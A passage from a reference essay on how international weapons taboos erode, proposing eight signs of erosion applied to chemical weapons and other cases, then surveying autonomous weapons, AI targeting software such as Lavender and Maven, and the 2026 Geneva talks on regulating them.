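Percy and Sandholtz disagree most directly with Panke and Petersohn about submarines and mercenaries, because Panke and Petersohn's 2012 paper treated both norms as dead or dying. The evidence that the submarine norm died is how Germany, Britain and the United States acted in the Second World War. The evidence that it survived starts with the Nuremberg trial, where Dönitz's lawyers argued that aircraft had made it too dangerous for submarines to rescue anyone. The judges replied that "the Protocol is explicit" and that a commander who could not rescue the people aboard a merchant ship had to let it pass, according to the judgment as reproduced by the French history site PHDN. The judges were also lenient about attacks on armed British ships. Together, these positions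 seem to show that the norm was modified, so that it still protected neutral ships but largely stopped protecting armed enemy ones.

But a judgment is better evidence of the law than of what navies would do. Since 1945 hardly any navy has had much reason to send submarines against merchant ships, so navies may have held back for lack of need rather than because of the rule. During the Iran–Iraq war in the 1980s, both sides attacked merchant ships in the Gulf, mostly without submarines, and in 1984 the Security Council condemned attacks on neutral shipping. The condemnation is indirect evidence that the general expectation that merchant ships deserve protection had survived, as Percy and Sandholtz would expect. Naval archives could show whether the specific rule for submarines still restrains anyone. If officers planning a blockade rejected submarine attacks because of the rule, even though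 the attacks would have helped, the norm still has force. If they never mentioned the rule, or had orders ready to ignore it, Panke and Petersohn have the better case.

The norm against mercenaries is harder to judge. Treaties of 1977 and 1989 made mercenary activity a crime, but enforcement depends on who counts as a mercenary, as King's College London's *Beyond mercenary* explains. Private military companies mostly fall outside the definitions. *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm against Mercenarism* describes a reversal in which some leaders adopted a new norm at the end of the twentieth century that made hired fighters legitimate again.

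Both sides can cite Russia as evidence. Mercenaries are illegal there, and officials long put private military companies in the same category as mercenaries. DIIS's *How the Wagner Group became legal in Russian discourse*, which covers ten years of official statements, finds that the companies came to seem legitimate without any change in the law. During the invasion of Ukraine, Russia amended its laws to recast fighters from Wagner, the best-known company, as "volunteers", according to EUISS, the European Union's security studies institute. Companies linked to Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have since joined the business in Africa, War on the Rocks reports.

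Percy and Sandholtz could rightly answer that governments would not bother to rename their fighters if the word "mercenary" had lost its stigma. But a stigma that governments can avoid by changing a name does not restrain them much. Western sanctions on Wagner are weak evidence for the norm, because the European Union's sanctions of December 2021 cited torture, killings and the destabilising of other countries rather than the fact that the men fought for money. Better evidence would be a government that turned down useful and well-behaved contractors because it thought hiring them was wrong. If no such case turns up, the old norm survives only as a stigma on the word.

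Part of the disagreement is about the word "death". Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only when it has ceased "to exist in any form", and almost no norm meets that standard. If replacement also counts as survival, it is hard to imagine what evidence could contradict them. It made little difference to a sailor on a merchant ship in 1942 that the rule protecting him would reappear in a judgment four years later. Their argument is more useful as a warning against despair after a bad decade than as a forecast of conduct in the next war.

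### Comparing the explanations

In a review of the field, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, trace many of its contradictory verdicts to different ideas of strength. A researcher who looks at treaties may find a norm healthy when one who counts violations finds it failing. They sort the explanations into five groups:

- power and coercion
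- socialisation and stigma
- disputes and crises
- precedent and deviance
- institutions and law

No group has prevailed, and the review calls for research that combines them and identifies the conditions under which a strong norm weakens or a weakened one recovers. As a step in that direction, the table compares the main explanations against the five preceding cases, with submarines and bombing on separate rows.

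| Case | Unpunished violations invite imitation | Strong challengers abolish precise rules and narrow vague ones | Disputes over validity do the damage | Norms usually recover or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks | Partly: enemies copied each other, but heavy punishment in 1917 did not deter Germany in 1939 | Partly: the precise rule broke but stayed in law | Poor fit: most arguments were about application | Good for the law, poor for wartime conduct |
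| City bombing | Partly: reprisals spread the practice, but Britain also had reasons of its own | Partly: governments stretched vague promises, though conditions were changing | Poor fit: governments kept claiming military targets | Good: new rules in 1977 |
| Gas and tear gas | Partly: violators repeated the act, but few others copied it | Poor fit: Russia denies the act instead of changing the rule | Partly: the norm held where nobody disputed it, but Russian conduct worsened without a dispute | Good: a stricter treaty followed Iraq's attacks |
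| Nuclear weapons | Untested | Untested | Poor fit for the 1950s | Untested |
| Assassination | Good, though some states needed no example | Good: a vague ban shrank | Poor fit, unless the redefinitions hid a challenge to validity | Partly: the ban survives with much less content |
| Landmines | Partly: states copied a lawful exit | Partly: a precise rule led to exits, but the challengers were weak | Good | Too early to tell near Russia, good elsewhere |

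No column fits every row, and several of the judgments are debatable. There are only a few cases, and researchers have studied most of them because something went wrong. Rules that held quietly, such as the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, are missing. Unpunished violations may be just as common among healthy norms, but nobody could tell from a list of norms in trouble. The theories also share much of their evidence. Both sides of the argument about norm death rely on the cases of submarines and mercenaries, and torture appears in most of the studies.

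Military usefulness complicates the comparison even more. In nearly every case, the rule came under pressure when breaking it promised a real advantage, so that advantage may explain much of what the theories attribute to wording, argument or weak punishment. A few cases help separate usefulness from these other causes. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves, although it would have been useful there. Whaling had almost no economic value left by the time the argument over it became a matter of principle, so a norm can lose acceptance even when its opponents have little to gain.

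## Eight signs that a taboo is eroding

Researchers who disagree about why norms weaken use much the same evidence to judge whether one has weakened. The best-known checklist, by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, has four indicators: stated agreement with the norm (which they call *concordance*), third parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation in institutions.

In *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021) complain that scholars call norms strong or weak without any agreed measure. They define strength as the extent to which people collectively expect a principle to be followed, and measure it with two indicators, international concordance and international institutionalisation. They applied these to two norms for dealing with past atrocities. Legal accountability, the expectation that those responsible will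 face justice, became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong. Truth-seeking, the expectation that a country will establish what happened, came later and is still weak.

The two checklists differ mainly in whether they count compliance. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon leave it out, which avoids the circular argument that violations prove a norm is weak and its weakness explains the violations. But a rule that everyone praises and many break would score well on their measure. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count both words and conduct, so a researcher has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

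Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, objects that both methods leave too much to the researcher, who must decide what a norm's core is or what counts as a violation. She prefers to follow the arguments that governments make to each other. In her account, a norm is stronger when its expectations are clearer, cover more situations, or are shared by more of the important governments. This approach suits open disputes but is less useful when a government hides what it does, because there is little argument to follow.

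The eight signs below are this reference's own synthesis of the published measures and the historical cases. No researcher has proposed or tested them as a set. Signs 1 and 2 concern words, signs 3 and 6 mostly conduct, sign 4 the reactions of others, and sign 5 the law. Signs 7 and 8 come more from the cases than from the checklists, though *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) counts the general public among the groups whose support makes a norm robust.

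### The signs one by one

Each sign is a change, so an observer needs the same kind of evidence from at least two dates.

*Sign 1: justification replaces denial.* This sign appears when someone who speaks for the accused government says that the act happened and was right, and nobody withdraws the statement. Such statements appear in United Nations records, press conferences and court filings. Iraq's foreign minister admitted and defended his country's use of gas in July 1988. The most common false alarm is a boast by someone who does not speak for the government. In May 2024, according to the UK government (2024), a reporter for the Russian channel RT presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainians. Russian diplomats continued to deny the practice.

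*Sign 2: exceptions and redefinition.* Observers can find these in legal opinions, military manuals and the declarations that governments attach to treaties, though the most important opinions may stay secret for years. A government shows this sign when it exempts an act that it used to treat as covered by the rule, as American lawyers did when they stretched the word "imminent". Many exceptions do less harm than they seem to. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia in 2008, it insisted that the case set no precedent, and so conceded that the rule protecting states' borders still stood. (Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Georgia six months later, so one exception may lead to others.) Stimmer adds that a narrower rule can be stronger if more governments accept it, so narrowing is a false alarm when acceptance grows enough to make up for it.

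*Sign 3: more frequent and wider use.* Monitoring groups, international inspectors and researchers who collect press reports all publish counts. Uses, users and kinds of target need separate counts, because one army can raise the number of uses without changing the other two. The increase should last more than a year and exceed any growth in the fighting as a whole. American strikes outside conventional battlefields, which rose from one in 2002 to 128 in 2010, easily pass that test. Better counting is the usual cause of false alarms, so a rise is more convincing when several kinds of observer report it. For example, *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict* (Crowley, Dando and Jordt, 2024) relies on the media, governments and civil society groups for its account of repeated tear gas use in Ukraine.

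*Sign 4: weaker reaction by others.* Votes, sanctions, expulsions and prosecutions are mostly public. Their timing matters as well as their number, as the Security Council's two-year delay in naming Iraq showed. But a slow investigation does not always mean a weak reaction. In *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria*, Cleverly, Blinken and colleagues (2023) welcomed the OPCW's report blaming the Syrian government for the 2018 attack on Douma. That report took almost five years, but American, British and French missiles hit Syria within a week of the attack.

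Counting signatures can also mislead. In November 2024, 59 countries joined a statement against using riot control agents in war, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has joined a statement*. Two years later, only 34 countries and the European Union joined a similar appeal. But the first statement supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in general. According to Fenbert (2026), *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, the second came from the countries' non-proliferation directors and responded to one Ukrainian report. So the lower number does not show that 25 governments lost interest.

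*Sign 5: legal retreat.* This sign includes withdrawals, suspensions, repeals and treaties that lapse without a replacement. It is the easiest sign to date, because treaty depositaries publish every notice of withdrawal and parliaments publish their votes. Lithuania, for example, left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Threats to leave often come to nothing. In January 2017 the African Union called on its members to consider leaving the International Criminal Court, but by 2024 only Burundi had left. A lapse can also be harmless. Most of the London Naval Treaty expired in 1936, but its parties kept the submarine article.

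*Sign 6: preparation for routine use.* An army's budgets, tenders, training manuals, exercises and rules on who may approve an attack show what it expects to do. The sign is strongest when using the weapon becomes the ordinary plan and lower-level officials gain the power to approve it. After September 2001, for instance, the CIA could add people to its list of targets without going back to the president. Preparation to defend or retaliate looks much the same from outside, which causes most false alarms. Both sides entered the Second World War prepared for gas warfare, but neither used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

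*Sign 7: loss of guardians.* A taboo may be eroding when the people who could once stop the act no longer can. To detect this, an observer has to rely on resignations, dismissals, testimony and, much later, memoirs. After 2001, civilian leaders overruled the American military lawyers who objected to harsh interrogation. Ordinary turnover explains most departures, so an observer should check whether the successor has the same powers and uses them.

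The eighth sign is that public opinion softens. Only polls that put the same question to the same population over several years can establish this. Such polls showed a drop in American opposition to torture between 2004 and 2009. Two surveys that word the question differently can show a similar drop even if nobody has changed their mind. Even when the wording stays the same, people may only be saying aloud what they already thought. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite research by Vicente Valentim, who found that once radical right parties sat in parliament, people became more likely to express preferences they had hidden. Such openness still weakens the norm, because people who hid their disagreement had been helping to uphold it.

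### Denial, punishment and silence

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann point out that norms often become visible only when someone breaks or disputes them. They judge a norm stable as long as most states obey it and still call breaches violations. They judge it to be eroding when breaches become widespread and people stop calling them violations.

By this test, a violation that the culprit denies and others punish is evidence that the norm still works, because the culprit expects condemnation and others supply it. After the 2017 sarin attack in Syria, President Putin first suggested that rebels were responsible and a year later questioned whether the attack had happened. Russia never argued that using sarin was acceptable, so Stimmer regards this as a dispute about facts, which harms a norm less than a dispute about what the norm requires. Some scholars expected violations to be especially damaging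 to the ban on torture because it allows no exceptions. Lesch (2023) argues in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* that violations can instead lead to the ban's development.

Denial is more worrying when the violation goes unpunished. Stimmer uses the term *covert exceptionalism* for the practice of publicly supporting a rule while hiding conduct that is hard to reconcile with it. If other governments know about the conduct and say nothing, their silence weakens the earlier consensus. The denial then protects the government's reputation but does little for the victims.

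Silence is hard to score. Stimmer treats it as indecision while several interpretations of a norm compete, and as tacit approval once one of them is about to prevail. She reasons that a government that disagrees should object in time to prevent a precedent, since in international law only persistent objectors can escape a new customary rule. That is a sensible legal presumption, but governments also keep quiet because they depend on the violator, doubt the facts or prefer to complain in private. When Britain, France and Germany issued a statement in January 2020 that did not mention the killing of Qassem Soleimani, they may have approved of it, or they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. It helps to check whether the same governments object when a rival does the same thing. If they do, they still hold the norm but apply it selectively, which belongs under sign 4.

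### Chemical weapons in 2013 and 2026

The table applies the signs to the worldwide rule against using chemicals, including tear gas, in war, as it stood at the end of 2013 and in November 2026. "Partial" means the evidence is mixed or concerns only one government, and "clear" means the evidence is good and concerns more than one government.

| Sign | 2013 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Justification replaces denial | Absent: Syria denied the sarin attack | Partial: official denials, but footage and boasts from the Russian side | Worse |
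| 2. Exceptions and redefinition | Partial: old American exceptions for defensive use of tear gas | Partial: the same exceptions, and no new Russian one | None |
| 3. More frequent and wider use | Partial: one government in one war | Clear: thousands of reported tear gas attacks, and nerve agents used on exiles | Worse |
| 4. Weaker reaction by others | Absent: threat of air strikes | Partial: sanctions and lost votes, but no official finding of who used the gas | Worse |
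| 5. Legal retreat | Absent: Syria joined the Convention | Absent: no member has left | None |
| 6. Preparation for routine use | Partial: Syria's stockpile | Partial: alleged Russian logistics and instructions | Moved from Syria to Russia |
| 7. Loss of guardians | Unknown | Partial: British accusations against Russian specialists | Cannot be compared |
| 8. Softer opinion | Unknown | Unknown: single surveys, nearly all American | Cannot be compared |

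Sign 1 needed the most judgement. According to the UK Defence Journal, Britain's armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, said Russia had publicly admitted using riot control agents. If he meant the videos that Russian units and reporters have shown, the admission is a boast rather than a government defence of the practice. Russia also still accuses Ukraine of using chemicals, which it would have little reason to do if it considered their use respectable.

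On sign 3, attacks became more frequent but less severe. The 2013 attack killed hundreds of people in one night, whereas Ukrainian prosecutors had attributed three deaths to chemicals by mid-2025. The change is real, but someone who scored only the use of nerve agents in war would probably find an improvement.

The reaction was weaker in 2026 than in 2013 but far from absent. In October 2024 Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's Radiological, Chemical and Biological Defence Troops, their commander Igor Kirillov and two of their laboratories, Chemistry World reported. Governments would respond less strongly to a milder chemical, and none was likely to threaten a nuclear power with air strikes. So part of the change in sign 4 is due to the weapon and the violator rather than a loss of concern. The same sanctions are the evidence for sign 7. These troops, whose job is to protect soldiers from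 chemical attack, are the Russian specialists who know the rule best, and if Britain is right they have helped to break it.

The law shows the least erosion. Membership of the Convention has risen to 193. Russia still works through the OPCW, and Izvestia reported in November 2026 that Moscow expected the organisation's experts to visit in 2027 to investigate its accusations. Syria has moved towards recovery, and *Syria discusses addressing ousted regime's chemical weapons legacy at OPCW event* (Hadawe, 2026) describes its new diplomats discussing how to deal with the weapons programme they inherited.

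Three signs worsened, and most of the evidence for all three comes from Russia's use of one kind of chemical. This is evidence that the taboo is eroding in Russian practice, but not that it has collapsed elsewhere. Combining the signs into a single score would hide that difference.

### Which signs come first

The dates below are rough, and several are matters of judgement. The submarine and bombing columns cover the Second World War.

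| Sign | Submarines | City bombing | Iraq's gas attacks | American targeted killing | Landmines in Europe | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Justification | August 1940 | 1945, partly | July 1988 | 2012 | March 2025 | None |
| 2. Exceptions | September 1939 | 1939 (Germany), 1942 (Britain) | None known | 2001–02 | None | None |
| 3. Wider use | October 1939 | September 1940 | From 1983 | 2008 | None by the five leavers | None |
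| 4. Weaker reaction | From December 1941 | By 1945 | From 1984 | By 2016 | 2025 | None: states condemned threats in 2022 |
| 5. Legal retreat | None | No treaty in force | None | 2001, in secret | 2025–26 | 2023–26 |
| 6. Preparation | By 1941 (United States) | Before 1939, partly | Before 1983 | 2001–02 | 2026 | Since the 1950s |
| 7. Loss of guardians | December 1941 | 1945 (American airmen) | Unknown | September 2001 | Unclear | None known |
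| 8. Softer opinion | No polls | By August 1945 | Unknown | By 2012 | Unclear | Mixed |

In the four cases where governments broke or evaded a rule, sustained public justification came ten months to about five years after wider use. This sign is dramatic, but the practice is usually well established by the time it appears. Exceptions and preparation tend to come earlier. American lawyers had reinterpreted the assassination ban, and the CIA had drawn up its list, six years before the strikes became frequent.

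The signs appeared in a different order for landmines. The five European governments argued openly for leaving the treaty, then left, and Finland planned its purchase only afterwards. Signs 1 and 5 can therefore give years of warning before any use if a treaty allows withdrawal. Sign 5 may never appear if the treaty doesn't allow it or if a government prefers to stay in. No state withdrew from the submarine rule or the ban on gas while states were breaking them.

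Preparing to use a weapon is an early sign that the taboo on it is eroding, but it predicts little by itself. Nuclear-armed states have planned and trained for nuclear use since the 1950s without using a nuclear weapon in war. For these states, a change in preparations would be more informative than the fact that they prepare, for example if they adopted a new doctrine for early use or let junior commanders decide whether to use the weapons.

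Public opinion is the least useful column because polling usually starts late. The polls on American drone strikes, for example, came ten years after the first strike.

### How far to trust the signs

A list of signs drawn from rules known to have weakened will naturally fit those rules. The six norms that Zimmermann and colleagues compared were all either highly disputed or completely eroded, according to *Norm Disputes*, PRIF's page on their research project. The cases here have a similar bias. Without a sample of healthy norms, nobody can say how often the signs also appear in norms that are not eroding.

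Secrecy is a second problem, because governments hide the early signs best. The CIA's new powers of 2001 and the American submarine order of 1941 were both secret. An observer at the time would have seen the signs in a different order from the table's, with public statements first and legal memos last. An observer who doesn't see signs 6 and 7 in a closed state can therefore conclude little about that state.

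Reporting is also uneven. A country with a free press, a parliament and regular polls produces far more evidence of redefinition, dissent and softening opinion than a dictatorship does. The United States has the fullest record in almost every case here, partly because it has done a great deal and partly because its officials leak and write memoirs. It is therefore safer to compare one country with itself over time than to rank countries.

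The signs also overlap. A government's speech announcing that it is leaving a treaty can meet signs 1 and 5, and its order for new weapons adds sign 6. Counting these as three separate warnings exaggerates the evidence. Two people scoring the same case may also disagree, especially about what "partial" means. The usual remedy is to have them score separately and compare results, but nobody has done this for this list.

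Announcing that a taboo is eroding could also speed its erosion. People tend to follow a norm when they expect others to follow it, so news of decline gives them a reason to stop. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe an experiment on climate change in which telling people that the public opposed action made them significantly less willing to act, while encouraging messages had only modest effects. That evidence concerns individuals, whereas governments have lawyers, allies and intelligence services to correct a false impression. But a minister who wants to break a rule would probably find it useful to quote experts who say that the rule no longer holds.

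Keeping quiet also does harm, because people can't defend a norm if they don't know it is in trouble. A sensible compromise is to report each violation along with the number of states that still obey the rule. For example, Russia has used tear gas thousands of times, but almost no other army has copied it. Readers who hear only about Russia may conclude that the ban has collapsed everywhere.

### A rule for reading them

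A single sign is a reason to look more closely. A cautious reader might suspect erosion when at least three signs worsen together over two years or more, the evidence comes from separate sources, and at least one of the signs concerns conduct (sign 3 or 6). The reader would also need to specify whose practice is eroding, because one state's conduct can deteriorate while other states still observe the taboo. Nobody has validated this rule, and the thresholds of three signs and two years are arbitrary.

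Past cases show the weaknesses of checking for these signs. It would have been too slow for the submarine rule, which gave way within a year. For targeted killing, it would have worked only for someone who knew about the secret orders and legal opinions. It would also have led to a warning about torture in the mid-2000s, when American officials had redefined torture, overruled military lawyers and used the methods on prisoners. That warning would have been accurate for the United States at the time but wrong as a forecast for the world, since very few governments copied the American arguments and Obama restored the ban in 2009.

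A proper test would start with a larger set of norms, including some that have caused no trouble, such as the ban on blinding laser weapons. Researchers would give scorers only the evidence available up to a certain year, then check whether the norms with several worsening signs did worse than the others over the next decade.

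## Lethal autonomous weapons

In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had made them standard equipment. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that lets its members write separate rules for particular weapons. The members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years. Meanwhile, several armies have fielded weapons that can find and attack some kinds of target on their own, which is a sign of an eroding taboo only if a taboo on such weapons had formed in the first place.

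### What there is to erode

Some people talk about autonomous weapons much as they would about poison gas. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines with the power to take human lives "morally repugnant". In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, told senators he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to kill a person. Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

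Most of these critics want *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The ICRC used it again in November 2026, in a statement quoted by the legal news site Jurist. Few governments reject the idea outright, but governments disagree about what it requires. On a strict reading, a person must approve every target, while a loose one requires only that a person tested the weapon properly and chose the area and the hours in which it may attack.

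Definitions of autonomous weapons differ. UN guidance cited by Jurist describes weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The UN definition is so broad that an anti-personnel mine nearly meets it. The Pentagon's definition concerns what a weapon can do "once activated", so a person may still decide when and where to switch it on. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon should count as autonomous only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch and it could learn to do more than its makers expected. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it while developing other autonomous weapons. The US military has not settled the matter either. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the military's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreed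 meaning for "autonomous weapons".

Nobody can assume that everyone knows what an autonomous weapon is, the way Elihu Root did with merchant ships when he refused to define them at the Washington conference of 1921–22. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's indicators, the norm of human control has wide but vague acceptance in words and no treaty of its own, and researchers can't measure compliance because governments haven't agreed what would count as a breach. The nearest precedent is probably the 1923 rules on air warfare, which lawyers admired but no government ratified.

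### How practice can make a norm

Bode and Huelss argue in a 2018 article and a later book that armed forces also make norms through practice, so it is a mistake to look for norms only in speeches and treaties. An engineer decides what the operator will see on the screen, a trainer decides how much the operator should trust it, and after some years that division of labour between operator and machine seems normal. Diplomats then treat weapons already in service as obviously acceptable and argue only about future ones.

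Their main example is air defence. Since about 1980 many warships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire by itself, because a sailor might have only seconds to react. The American Patriot missile system also has an automatic mode. The operator's job in such systems has gradually changed from finding and judging targets to watching the machine do it, with a chance to approve or cancel its choice. To use that chance properly, an operator has to understand how the system reaches its conclusions, know enough about what is happening outside to doubt them, and have time to think. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts found that operators often lacked one or more of these.

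Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate the problem. In March a Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, accepted the classification and killed both airmen. Less than two weeks later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board found that the operating routine was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software.

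Practice alone could be just a habit rather than a norm, but governments at the CCW have also repeatedly treated existing air defences as outside the problem, which amounts to a claim about what is acceptable. That part of Bode and Huelss's argument seems right to me as a description of the diplomacy, and it explains why weapons that have been in service for forty years provoke so little protest.

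It is weaker as a forecast, because air defences mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and someone who accepts that may still object to a machine that targets people.

### From radar hunters to machine vision

Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the 1990s, was an early autonomous weapon built for attack rather than defence. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. The Harpy detects enemy radar signals and dives on their source without a person choosing the particular radar. Israel sold it to several countries, including China and India, with little public objection. Most later loitering munitions instead sent video to an operator who chose the target.

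In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions the previous year to pursue the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person, or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, but news outlets reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed the button.

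Jamming gave both armies in the Ukraine war a strong reason to automate their drones. It often cuts the radio link to a small attack drone in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the camera fixed on it and steers the drone into it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such autonomy raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

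A drone with terminal guidance does not meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. But it is close to full autonomy. If the software loses a truck behind some trees and locks on to another one, it has in effect selected a target, perhaps without anybody intending it. Other developers have taken this step deliberately. In October 2023 the makers of the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that it had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Both sources have an interest in their claims being believed, because the Saker Scout's makers sell the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

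By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflicts but not widely, ABC News reported. Brazil's delegate told the CCW that month that autonomous weapons "are already in use", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Official labels are little help in checking such statements. For example, the United States used a new type of cheap one-way attack drone in the 2026 war with Iran that it had earlier described as able to operate autonomously, but this may mean only that the drone flies itself to coordinates a person has entered.

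### Software that proposes targets

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military used a program called Lavender to rate residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Lavender, Israel's best-known military AI in Gaza, does not fire weapons. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they knew it was wrong in about one case in ten, and that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

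The American counterpart is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir has since developed it into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and proposes targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026. Bot Mutiny says that, according to investigative reports cited by The Guardian, the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour.

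A person can remain formally in charge at almost any speed of decision-making. If each approval took 20 seconds, six people working without a break could give 1,000 an hour. If each took five minutes, the same rate would require more than 80 people. A rule requiring only that a human decide would permit both arrangements, although the first leaves the human about as much room for judgement as the Patriot crews had in 2003.

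One strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in the strike.

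These explanations are compatible, since an old record could wrongly list a building as military, software could pass the record on quickly, and a hurried officer could approve the strike. To establish what AI contributed, investigators would need to know whether the proposal to strike the school came from Maven or an older list, how long the reviewers had to check it, and whether they could see how old the information was. None of that is public. Whatever AI contributed, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not have covered the strike if a person approved it.

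### The talks in Geneva

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a new rule. It has not added a protocol since 2003. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, and the group adopted a non-binding text that The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called a breakthrough.

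On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The CCW committee chair's draft mandate for the coming review conference allowed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and asked for a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to finish in 2027.

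The review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran overnight into Saturday morning. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, raised procedural objections, and cited its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reported that a Russian official, Oleg Postnikov, had already refused in October to support an immediate ban. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also described Russian stalling on the final scheduled day.

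The conference gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Members will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a binding treaty, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

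The size of the majority for a treaty on autonomous weapons depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The 163 votes in October were for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. According to The Guardian, countries including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

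Russia accepts the laws of war and says they are enough, and none of the five opponents argues that machines should be free to kill without limits. The dispute is over whether a new norm is needed. Neither of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's categories fits it neatly, because both assume that a norm already exists. Their finding that governments care about fair treatment may still apply. Several countries outside the CCW could not take part in the negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

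### American policy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials prefer this phrase to "meaningful human control" because the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories from this review, including supervised defences against sudden missile attacks and weapons that pursue only targets an operator has selected. It also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review for urgent military need.

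It is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, not a ban on them, though news reports have sometimes called it a ban. In July 2026, Tan argued for updating its definitions rather than replacing them.

On 20 November 2026, while delegates at the Geneva conference were still arguing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a fuller quotation in Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026), Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The word "major" could leave nearly every drone strike outside the understanding. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi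 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding does suggest that both leaders think the public expects a person to be in charge.

### The case for autonomy and the case against

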